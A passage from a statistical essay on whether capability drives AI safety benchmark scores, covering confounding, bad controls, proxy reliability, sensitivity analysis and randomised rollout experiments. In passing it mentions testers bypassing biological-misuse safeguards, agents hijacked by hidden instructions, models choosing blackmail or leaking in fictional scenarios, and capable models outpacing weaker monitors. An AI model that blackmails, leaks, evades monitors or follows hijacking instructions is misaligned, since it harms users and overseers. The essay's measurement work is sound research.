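But the jailbreak tests also give the objection some support. Ren and colleagues also ran everything on 27 base models and say that the results were generally similar. On the human-written jailbreaks, however, the correlation with capability was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. Base models have had no safety post-training, so the simplest reading is that more capable models comply with more harmful requests unless developers train them not to, and that post-training offset part of this tendency. The comparison is rough because the two panels are not identical and base models respond to requests in odd ways. Still, it suggests that post-training can greatly change a benchmark's correlation with capability.

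The objection has become more serious since then. In Zhu's 2026 panel, release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading capability factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the time trend from every test lowered that factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points. In a panel like this, any safety practice that improved steadily over the same period would correlate with capability.

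WMDP shows how a correlation could change without any change to the test. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and they marked refusals as wrong. When wrong answers count as safe, a very capable model can look safe just because its developer trained it to refuse. If enough strong models refused like this, the 2024 correlation of −0.88 would weaken and might eventually turn positive.

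Ren and colleagues accept part of this point, since they recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change. The correlations they found were real, and timing alone explains few of them. But these correlations reflect the models and training methods of that period, not permanent properties of the benchmarks.

### Resistance to attack in frontier models

In December 2025 the British government published the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems. One part compares models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks that people had devised for a public competition. The report uses GPQA as a measure of capability, whereas in the 2024 study it was one of the supposed safety benchmarks.

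The Institute found "minimal correlation", with an R² of 0.097, so a straight line through the data accounts for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Taking the square root gives a correlation of 0.31 in size, which is weak but perhaps stronger than 0.097 suggests. Distinguishing a correlation of that size from zero would take around 40 independent models. R² also doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the competition, reports that more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall but that individual models followed no consistent pattern.

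The Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into building, testing and deploying them. For example, its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way around one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another leading system released six months later.

This example does not isolate effort, because the later system may have differed in many other ways. Comparisons within a single model provide a better argument. The Institute found that one model could be far harder to attack on biological misuse than on other kinds of harmful request. The model's general capability, base model and compute are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Effort is a natural explanation, because developers have concentrated on biological misuse. Another explanation, which the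 Institute mentions, is that some subjects have few legitimate uses and are therefore easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

Its conclusion about effort is plausible, but it is a judgement by experienced testers. Neither axis of the GPQA comparison measures effort, and a weak correlation with capability would be consistent with many causes other than effort.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

In September 2026, Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models similarly. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely differed from the typical one, and four more on which formatting problems distorted the rankings. They then computed the rank correlation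 across models for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in similar orders. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, and many of the correlations for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were near or below zero. On average, the correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. This gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older, weaker models don't explain it.

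Capability benchmarks with different labels agreed about as well as those with the same label, apart from summarisation. This supports using a single capability score, at least for ranking models on tests of this kind.

There is no similar case for a single safety score. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones that merely looked suspicious, with an average correlation of −0.42 between the two kinds of test. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's level on each benchmark, adjusting for question difficulty. For the 134 models with complete data, a single factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted badly. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness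 and contextual harm, explained 77%. The first two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

An engineer who averages such tests into one safety score is therefore combining measures that move separately or in opposite directions. The average's correlation with capability will depend on how many tests of each kind it includes.

Low agreement does not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues note that a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not be correlated. Some of the agreement that does exist may come from how the tests are scored, since benchmarks that used a language model as a judge resembled one another more than benchmarks that shared a concept did.

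As suspected, accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. When developers release a commercial model, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result they report.

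### Why the results differ

The 2024 study by Ren and colleagues disagrees much less with the AI Security Institute's findings when we compare similar tests. The Institute measured resistance to attack, and Ren and colleagues also found fairly weak correlations for attacks of that kind. Their high correlations came from other benchmarks. The signs of the correlations differ, but both results are imprecise.

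The models also differ, since the 2024 panel contained open-weight models with half a billion to 180 billion parameters, while the Institute concentrates on the most advanced systems available. When a panel covers a narrower range of capability, correlations with capability shrink. In the simple linear case, halving the spread of capability scores reduces a correlation of 0.48 to about 0.26, even if training is unchanged.

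Noisy tests also lower the measured correlation. If repeated measurements of capability correlate at 0.9 and repeated measurements of safety correlate at 0.5, a true correlation of 0.48 between capability and safety would appear as 0.48 × √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.32.

The correlation also depends on when the models were released, because developers keep changing how they train them. In their audit of agent-safety tests, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety among 21 models, and 0.07 among 19 newer ones.

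These correlations don't show what causes what, because the researchers all compared finished models and did not vary anything in training. For instance, MT-Bench scores correlate at 0.79 with capability and 0.80 with compute. More compute could raise both capability and MT-Bench scores, the tests could overlap, or capability could itself raise MT-Bench scores. To tell these explanations apart, we would need models that are unusually capable or incapable for their compute. Ren and colleagues had very few, since their base models ranked in almost the same order on capability and compute, with a correlation of 0.965.

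A weak correlation doesn't rule out an effect of capability either, since helpful and harmful effects can cancel out. One harmful effect, according to the Institute, is that a more capable model may understand requests that a weaker monitoring system cannot read.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher scores on a version of MMLU, a knowledge test, went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. After subtracting each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so almost all of the original relationship came from average differences between models and between languages. In English, the models averaged 89.2% on the knowledge test and attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time. In Spanish, the figures were 87.7% and 48.3%. A 1.5-point gap in knowledge seems unlikely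 to explain a 13.8-point gap in attack success. Developers may do more of their safety training in English.

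## Adjusting the comparison for training factors

An engineer who knows something about how developers made the models can compare those that share inputs such as compute, data or safety work, which is better than just correlating the models' scores. Choosing which inputs to hold fixed is hard, because some adjustments remove confounding and others create a correlation that wasn't there before.

### Back-door paths

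The engineer wants to know whether an arrow runs from capability to safety. A back-door path is any other route between the two that starts with an arrow pointing into capability. Here are two:

capability score ← compute → safety score

capability score ← compute ← developer resources → safety post-training → safety score

Both paths can make the scores correlate even if capability has no effect on safety. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the rules for blocking them. Holding fixed a common cause, or a link in the middle of a chain, blocks the path. A path through a collider is already blocked, but holding fixed the collider, or anything it affects, opens the path. Under the back-door criterion, a set of controls is sufficient if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that capability affects.

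The engineer doesn't have to measure everything. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) points out that a good control need not be a common cause, because a variable elsewhere on the confounding path can also block it. A company with exact records of compute and safety post-training could therefore leave its own resources out of the adjustment, provided that resources affect the scores only through those two factors. More benchmark results can't settle whether that condition holds, because it depends on how people make models.

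Adjusting for one confounder but not another can give a worse estimate than not adjusting at all. In the earlier example, where safety post-training slightly reduced capability, the two scores correlated at 0.27 although neither affected the other. Holding compute fixed moved the correlation to −0.44, further from the true effect of zero. Compute had been raising the correlation and post-training had been lowering it, so they partly cancelled until the adjustment removed compute's contribution. Controlling for compute is therefore not, on its own, a reason to trust the adjusted correlation more than the unadjusted one.

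### Controls that hurt

Whether controlling for a variable helps depends on the question. The table compares the engineer's question with the related question of what total effect pretraining compute has on safety.

| Held fixed | Effect of capability on safety | Total effect of compute on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | helps | is the cause under study |
| Safety post-training | helps | usually helps |
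| Developer | usually helps | usually helps |
| Base model | helps | removes the whole effect |
| Capability score | is the cause under study | hurts |
| Release, downloads, popularity | hurts | hurts |

Adjusting for capability biases the estimate in the right-hand column because capability is a mediator. Suppose that one unit of compute raises capability by 0.8, one unit of capability raises safety by 0.5, and compute adds another 0.2 to safety by other routes. The total effect of compute is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A regression that also includes capability gives 0.2, which omits the two-thirds of the effect that passes through capability.

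Even the 0.2 is right only if nothing else affects both scores. Capability is also a collider, since compute and safety post-training both affect it. In the earlier example with the correlation of 0.27, capability has no effect on safety and the true effect of compute is 0.6, but adding capability to the regression raises the estimate to 1.07. This happens because, among equally capable models, those with more compute must on average have had more of the post-training that lowers capability, and that post-training raises their safety scores.

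Outsiders can't avoid selection on release, but they can leave download counts and user ratings out of the regression. These come after release, so controlling for them can cause similar bias. In a worked example in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, controlling for a collider gave an estimate of −0.19 when the true coefficient was 0.20.

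The bias from selection is mild in one case. If a company decided whether to release a model based only on its safety score, the selection would distort the size of any effect of capability but would not create an effect where there was none, as Cinelli and colleagues show for controls that only the outcome affects.

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), another textbook, warns that adjusting for everything settled before training can introduce bias, though it describes the practice as common. For example, an industry award given before training might go to developers with either brilliant engineers or a strong safety culture. Engineers raise capability, culture raises safety, and the award affects neither score. Among the winners, a developer without brilliant engineers must have a strong safety culture, so adjusting for the award creates a false trade-off between capability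 and safety.

Controlling for a training factor can also amplify existing bias. Suppose extra mathematics text raises capability by 0.4 and has no effect on safety, while unmeasured compute raises capability and safety by the usual 0.8 and 0.6. The slope of safety on capability is then 0.48, and all of it is spurious. Adjusting for mathematics text increases the slope to 0.57, because the adjustment removes variation in capability that is unrelated to safety and keeps the variation due to compute.

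### Regression at fixed compute

Suppose the engineer has settled on compute, release date and developer as controls. The regression that Mertens and colleagues used for capability is easy to adapt:

safety = a + b × capability + c × log(compute) + release period + developer + error

Here b is the expected difference in safety between two models that differ by one unit of capability but share everything else in the equation. We can get the same b by regressing capability and safety separately on the controls, then regressing the safety residuals on the capability residuals. The estimate therefore uses only the variation in capability that remains among models with the same compute, period and developer.

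In some panels, capability follows compute so closely that very little variation in capability is left at fixed compute. The rank correlation between the two is 0.965 among Ren and colleagues' base models. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, only 1 − 0.965², or about 7%, of the variation in capability is left. The margin of error on b is then nearly four times as wide as it would be if capability and compute were unrelated, and making up for this would take about 15 times as many models.

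If noise in the tests accounts for 5% of the variation in capability scores, most of the remaining 7% is noise.

Other panels leave more variation after adjustment. Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores to compute across their 809 models, and 45% among major developers. Depending on the sample, 32% to 47% of the variation remains after accounting for compute, period and developer together. Even within one developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of compute efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as one at the 90th percentile to reach the same score.

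That is plenty of variation, and Mertens and colleagues suggest it comes from fine-tuning choices, specialisation and experimentation, among other things. Fine-tuning can change safety directly, so the models that make the estimate possible may also be the ones with the worst remaining confounding. I don't see a statistical way around this, so someone has to find out why the more capable model was more capable.

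Researchers who doubt that the relationships are linear can make the same adjustment using ranks. To compute a partial rank correlation, Wang and colleagues ranked the models on each of the two quantities and on the control, regressed each quantity's ranks on the control's ranks, and took the rank correlation of the residuals. This weakens the assumption about the shape of the relationship, but the choice of controls matters just as much.

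### Comparisons within a family

Another option is to compare only models from the same developer, or only models built on the same base model. Comparing within a developer removes confounding from factors its models share, such as the developer's safety culture, but not from differences in compute or safety work between them.

Comparing only models descended from the same base model is stricter, because they all share exactly the same pretraining. Jin and colleagues note that the base-model column of their public leaderboard often names a model that is itself a fine-tuned version of another model, so they worked out the true base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 models. This helped them fill in missing scores for descendants of Qwen2.5-14B, because predictions based only on its other descendants were more accurate than predictions based on the whole leaderboard.

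Jin and colleagues also draw causal conclusions. They found that a simple causal chain from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematics fitted the scores well for the descendants of four base models. The causal interpretation depends on strong assumptions, including that the same few capabilities determine benchmark scores in the same way for all four base models. The comparison within a base model is useful even to someone who rejects these assumptions.

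This design's weakness for the engineer is that only post-training varies. Post-training can change both scores directly, so the design removes confounding by pretraining but does not reduce confounding by post-training. It also measures only the effects of capability that comes from fine-tuning, and capability from a bigger pretraining run might have quite different effects.

### Putting model size inside the capability score

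So far the capability score has been fixed before the adjustment begins. Kearns instead estimates capabilities and the influence of model size together, in what he calls the structured capabilities model. It has two layers:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

test result = weighted sum of capabilities + error specific to that test

Kearns first transformed the test results to account for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow as models get larger. Kearns then fitted the statistical model to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

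When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. An ordinary factor model, with no size variable and no transformation, produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. Kearns considers this factor a proxy for size. It disappeared in the structured capabilities model, where the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

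I think the transformation is mostly responsible for that. A version with transformed scores but no size variable gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The better reason to include size is that it improved two standard measures of fit that penalise complexity. The structured model also predicted held-out subtasks somewhat better than principal components did, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

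An engineer could extend the model by adding a safety factor, letting size influence both capability and safety, and checking whether the parts of each that size doesn't explain still correlate. Kearns included no safety benchmarks, so his results don't show whether they do. He calls the model "purely observational" and says his results give no rigorous basis for causal claims. The model assumes that size influences capability, and even if the data fit that assumption well, models with other causal assumptions may fit just as well.

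### When the control is only a proxy

Parameter count is a convenient control, but it doesn't reflect how much text the model was trained on. Compute estimates for secretive companies can be far from the true values, and release date only roughly tracks improvements in methods. Controlling for any of these proxies removes only part of the confounding.

Go back to the simplest example, where compute T has effects of 0.8 on the capability score C and 0.6 on the safety score S, and the two scores correlate at 0.48 only because of it. Now suppose that the engineer has only a noisy measure of T, with a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of its variance comes from T and the rest is error. The partial correlation of C and S, controlling for a proxy X, is

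(r_CS − r_CX × r_SX) / √((1 − r_CX²)(1 − r_SX²)).

The proxy's correlations with the two scores are 0.8 × √0.7 = 0.67 and 0.6 × √0.7 = 0.50. Putting these into the partial correlation formula gives 0.144 / 0.643, or about 0.22, although the true value is zero.

| Reliability of the proxy | Partial correlation left over |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.48 |

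Collecting more models makes this problem worse. With 20 models, few people would conclude much from a partial correlation of 0.22. With about 80 independent models, it would be statistically significant roughly half the time, and with 400, almost always.

Psychologists have the same trouble with questionnaires. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings left a spurious relationship 92% of the time. In their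 calculations, the risk of a false finding usually peaked at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because a worse measure tends to hide every relationship and a better one removes the confounding.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the true quantity and the measurement error separately. With a single proxy, the analyst has to supply the reliability. The correction divides r_CX × r_SX in the formula by the reliability, and does the same to the squared correlations under the square root. In the example, the correct reliability of 0.7 gives a corrected partial correlation of zero, while assuming 0.8 gives 0.11 and assuming 0.6 gives −0.21. A fairly small error in the assumed reliability of the compute estimates could therefore determine whether capability seems to help or harm safety.

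### How strong would a missing factor have to be?

Some factors have no usable measure. For example, nobody outside a company knows how many hours its staff spent on safety post-training. Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the result away. The approach goes back to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer. If some hidden trait explained why smokers get the disease more often, they asked, how closely would it need to be tied to each of the two?

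The version in wide use for regression comes from Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*. It needs two numbers, both of them shares of what is left after the measured controls have done their work. Let R²_C be the share of leftover capability variation that the missing factor explains, and R²_S the share of leftover safety variation, with capability also accounted for. The size of the bias is then

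√(R²_S × R²_C / (1 − R²_C)) × (spread of leftover safety / spread of leftover capability).

A missing factor does serious damage only if it is related to both scores. If either share is zero, so is the bias.

Cinelli and Hazlett summarise this in a robustness value, the strength at which a factor equally related to both would reduce the estimate to zero. For a partial correlation r, take f² = r² / (1 − r²). The robustness value is

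½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

The spurious 0.22 from the noisy compute measure has a robustness value of about 0.20, so a missing factor that explained 20% of the leftover variation in each score would reduce it to zero. A factor that explained less of the variation in one score could do the same if it explained enough of the variation in the other. In this example, the missing factor is the part of compute that the proxy didn't capture. It explains about 35% of the leftover variation in capability and only 10% in safety, which is exactly enough to account for the 0.22.

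In a harsher test, the missing factor explains all the leftover variation in safety. It would then need to explain just 5% of the leftover variation in capability.

The usual way to judge whether 20% is a lot is to compare it with a measured factor. If release date explains 10% of the leftover variation in each score, the missing factor would have to be roughly twice as strong as release date. It seems entirely possible to me that safety post-training is that strong, since it can make two models with the same base behave very differently.

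*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) shows that the standard calculation makes results look more fragile than they are when whole groups share the supposed cause. Pretraining compute is shared in this way by all descendants of one base model. A missing factor that is also the same for the whole group can't explain differences within it. The paper's example is a study of how a county's exposure to rising seas affects its residents' views on climate policy. Only about a third of the leftover variation in opinion was between counties, and allowing for this raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. An engineer studying compute could make the same correction by averaging the scores of each base model's descendants before running the analysis.

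Sensitivity analysis doesn't show whether the missing factor exists. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that most work on sensitivity analysis concerns unmeasured confounding, and lists handling several kinds of bias at once as an open challenge. A panel of released models with noisy compute estimates and overlapping tests has several of these biases.

### Agent safety, adjusted for knowledge

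The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues is a good example of what adjustment can achieve in practice. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm covered most of the models, but AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, covered only five. They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions, and tested every model in the same way.

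They compared these results with three outside measures. The first was a model's success at 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a test of agents. The second was how often the model avoided blackmail and leaking across 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was how safely it handled 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three known jailbreaks.

The audit found problems before any adjustment. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm also disappeared as the panel grew from seven models to 18.

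Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at the customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The difference between these correlations was fairly secure, and it held when any single developer was left out. The −0.44 itself was less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to 0.09. When Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 40 models, it shrank to −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.22, but the interval for the change also included zero, so they can't tell whether the correlation really changed. Over the same expansion, capability's correlation with resisting jailbreaks went from 0.08 to 0.34.

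Then they looked within developers:

| Developer | Capability and resisting jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | 0.26 | −0.14 | |

Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even Mistral's perfect −1.00 would turn up by chance one time in 24. I wouldn't read the near-zero averages as evidence that capability has no effect. Its effect may differ between companies, or each company may have changed its safety training as its models improved.

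After adjusting the safety ranks for capability, Wang and colleagues estimated that differences between developers accounted for 34% of the remaining variation for blackmail and leaks and 57% for jailbreaks. They add that these estimates are not causal, because their capability measure may miss skill at acting as an agent and each developer contributes only a few models.

The largest adjusted correlation in the audit was between two safety tests. With capability held fixed, models that did less of AgentHarm's harmful tasks were also safer under jailbreaks, with a partial rank correlation of 0.72 among 19 models. Resampling whole developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Capability was almost unrelated to jailbreak safety in this panel, so the adjustment probably changed little. Some agreement is expected because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. Wang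 and colleagues treat the correlation as a sign that the two tests measure something in common, which is a much weaker claim than that they measure general safety.

Even this result depends on two models that had no valid AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have been 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

None of the three main safety benchmarks had a detectable relationship with success at the customer-service tasks once capability was held fixed. This is weak evidence of no relationship, because the panel had only 18 models. At that size, a correlation has to be about 0.62 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Wang and colleagues estimate that they had about a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 50 independent models, but the 41 models in their expanded panel came from only 12 developers.

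## What random assignment of users to model variants identifies

Because the product manager's rollout question is about users, whatever leads them to pick one variant over the other is another confounder.

Suppose a company lets 100,000 users choose between variants A and B, which are the same model under different names. Ten per cent of the users are vulnerable, perhaps because they are in a mental health crisis. Whichever variant they use, 2% of the vulnerable users come to harm, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. B has a reputation for warmth, so 80% of the vulnerable users choose it, but only 20% of the others do.

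| | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Other users | 72,000 | 18,000 |
| Cases of harm | 112 | 178 |
| Harm rate | 0.15% | 0.68% |

B looks four and a half times as dangerous as A, although the two variants are identical. Even if B halved everyone's risk, its harm rate would be 0.34%, still more than double A's. The product manager might then withdraw a variant that was protecting people.

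A company that knew which users were vulnerable could compare equally vulnerable users on the two variants and find 2% on both, but companies often don't know this. According to OpenAI's report *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the platform doesn't collect even users' gender or their previous experience with AI. The same bias affects ratings of quality. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries highly.

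Suppose instead that the company assigns each user to a variant by coin toss. About 5,000 vulnerable users will land in each group, and chance will rarely move that number by more than 100. The expected harm rate is 0.29% on both variants. In 19 experiments out of 20, the observed rates will differ by less than 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.53 when users chose for themselves.

### From group means to the average treatment effect

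Let Z be the variant that the coin assigns to a user, and Y the harm that the company records for that user, 1 if there is any and 0 if not. The company can compute

E(Y | Z = B) − E(Y | Z = A),

the difference between the groups' harm rates. What it wants is the average treatment effect, T = E(Y_B) − E(Y_A), where Y_B and Y_A are again the harm a user would meet with each variant. Getting from one to the other takes two steps for each group. For the B group, they are

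E(Y | Z = B) = E(Y_B | Z = B)

E(Y_B | Z = B) = E(Y_B).

The opening line equates the harm recorded in the B group with what B does to those users. Three assumptions go into it.

One assumption is that B is a well-defined variant. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2017) states the requirement formally: a treatment must not come in different versions that lead to different outcomes. If engineers patch B halfway through the experiment, Y_B, the outcome under B, refers to two different variants, and the estimate averages over a mixture that nobody will launch. The company should therefore freeze everything that shapes the replies, including the model, hidden instructions, filters and tools. B's replies can still vary at random between conversations, provided that the same random process generates them throughout the experiment.

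Another assumption is no interference, meaning that one user's assignment doesn't affect another user's outcome. In *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, Jeunen (2023) recalls Rubin's example of a field trial in which rain washes fertiliser from one plot onto the next. Chatbot users can similarly pass the chatbot's advice to each other. Jeunen points out that the assumption also fails when variants keep learning from each other's users, even if those users never meet.

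The company must also measure harm equally well in both groups. Suppose the true rate of harm is 0.29% for both variants, but the company's detection software, which engineers tuned on transcripts from B, detects 80% of cases on B and only 50% on A. The recorded rates are then 0.23% for B and 0.145% for A, and B looks worse because the software detects more of its cases. If the software missed half the cases in both groups, the ratio of the recorded rates would be correct, but the difference between them would be half the true difference.

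Random assignment justifies the other line of the derivation, which replaces the users who got B with all users. Assignment doesn't depend on loneliness, curiosity or criminal intent, so the users who get B are, on average, like all users. This holds even for traits the company has never measured or thought of, which is the main advantage over adjustment. Repeating the two steps for A and subtracting gives T.

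When users choose for themselves, the replacement fails. The difference in harm rates then splits into two parts:

E(Y_B − Y_A | chose B) + [E(Y_A | chose B) − E(Y_A | chose A)].

The left-hand term is B's effect on the people who chose it. The bracketed term is how much more harm those people would have encountered than the others if everyone had used A. In the example, B has no effect, so the bracketed term is the full 0.53 points. Even if everything else in the derivation holds, logging a billion conversations would not remove this error.

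T is an average, so it can hide opposite effects on different kinds of user. Suppose B cuts harm among vulnerable users from 2% to 1% but raises it among the others from 0.1% to 0.2%. Overall harm falls only from 0.29% to 0.28%. An experiment with 50,000 users in each group would probably show no overall difference, but separate analyses of the two kinds of user would clearly show both effects. Those estimates are as causal as T if the company sorts people by something fixed before random assignment, such as their answers to an earlier survey. If it sorts them by something that happened afterwards, such as the length of their conversations, randomisation no longer protects the comparison, because the variant may have affected that length.

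### When users don't stay on the variant they were given

The company randomly chooses which variant to offer each user, but users may not stick to it. They may switch to the old version through a menu or open a second account.

Go back to the identical variants, with 50,000 users in each group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 vulnerable users assigned to A miss B's supposed warmth and switch to it, and that nobody else switches. An analyst could then handle the data in three ways:

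| Analysis | Harm rate for A | Harm rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| By the variant people used | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Leaving out those who switched | 0.22% | 0.29% |
| By assigned variant | 0.29% | 0.29% |

Only analysis by assigned variant gives the right answer. It keeps the two groups comparable because it counts the switchers in group A, to which they were randomly assigned. The other analyses let users' own choices affect who is counted in each group. Leaving out the switchers removes vulnerable people from only one group, even though it can seem like the cautious option.

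Medical researchers call a comparison of users by the variant they were assigned, even if they later switched, an intention-to-treat analysis. It estimates the effect of being assigned to B, including any switching that follows. This is useful if users will be able to switch in the same way after launch. If the company plans to retire A at launch, the experiment understates B's effect, because users will no longer be able to switch to A.

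Switching usually shrinks the estimated effect towards zero. Suppose B raises harm from 0.2% to 0.4%, and a quarter of the users assigned to B go straight back to A. If they are typical users, the B group's rate will be 0.35%, and the apparent effect will fall from 0.20 percentage points to 0.15. Researchers testing a new drug tend to regard this shrinkage as conservative, because it makes a benefit harder to claim. But in a safety experiment, the same shrinkage can make a harmful variant look harmless, because the people the variant bothered most have left it.

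An analyst can correct for the dilution under some extra assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers this problem as an encouragement design, in which assignment encourages people to take a treatment without forcing them. The estimate is the difference in harm between the assigned groups divided by the difference in the share of each group that used B, which here is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20 points.

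This assumes that assignment affects harm only through the variant a person uses, and that nobody would use B only when assigned to A. Even then, the result applies only to people whose choice follows their assignment. It excludes people who would switch away from B even if assigned to it, and they may be the people the company should worry about most. The calculation also requires classifying each person as having used B or not. Someone who took bad advice from B on Monday and switched to A on Tuesday has been exposed to B, so counting that person as a user of A would break the first assumption.

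The company may also move users between models itself. Suppose its software sends every conversation about self-harm to a third model, C, whatever the user's group. The experiment then compares A backed up by C with B backed up by C. The two groups may well have the same rate of self-harm, but that would not be evidence that B handles the subject as well as A, because B never handled it. Routing is harder to deal with when it depends on the variant. If the software steps in whenever a draft reply looks risky, and B produces more risky drafts, the conversations that stay with B will be unusually low-risk. Comparing users by assigned variant is still valid if the analyst also counts harm in the routed conversations.

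### One contrast, many differences

Random assignment prevents users' traits from influencing which variant they use, but it does not remove the differences that training created between the variants. T is therefore the combined effect of all the differences between A and B, in capability, safety training, tone and speed.

Put numbers on it. On scales from 0 to 100, A scores 60 for capability and 70 for safety, while B scores 70 and 75. The experiment is large enough for chance to be negligible, and harm is 0.29% on A and 0.24% on B, so T is −0.05 percentage points. Let c be the change in harm if only capability had changed, s the change if only safety training had, and i whatever extra comes from changing both together. Leaving aside tone, speed and the rest, all the company has learned is that

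c + s + i = −0.05.

Many sets of values satisfy this equation:

| Capability alone (c) | Safety training alone (s) | Both together (i) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| +0.10 | −0.15 | 0 |
| +0.05 | 0 | −0.10 |

The rows have very different implications for the next model. If the top row is true, more capability should reduce harm further. If the third row is true, a developer who raises capability and leaves safety training unchanged will put users in danger. Ten times as many users would make the −0.05 estimate more precise but would not help show which row is true.

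Regression can't separate the two effects either. Every user of A has a model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 70, and every user of B has one with scores of 70 and 75, so the two scores are perfectly correlated across users. Regressing harm on capability alone gives 0.005 percentage points less harm per capability point, and regressing it on safety alone gives 0.01 points less per safety point. Both estimates come from the same difference between two harm rates. If both scores go into one regression, the equations have no unique solution, and most software will quietly drop one of the scores. To estimate separate effects, developers have to build further variants in which the attributes don't all change at once.

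Random assignment is even less able to answer the engineer's question of whether capability raised the safety score, because the company measured both scores before any user had seen B. The harm rates do give weak evidence that the safety test predicts harm among users, since the variant with the better safety score also did less harm. But this is only one comparison, and a useless test would rank the two variants correctly about half the time.

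A product manager deciding whether to launch B does not need to know which of its attributes caused any reduction in harm, because they can only launch B as a whole.

### The MIT-OpenAI study

In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a well-known randomised experiment on chatbot users. It shows how easily a study can report causal and non-causal findings together.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use a specially created ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, combining three chat modes with three conversation types. The modes were text, a voice with an engaging personality, and a voice with a more distant, professional one. Some participants received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some received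 a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. The researchers used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

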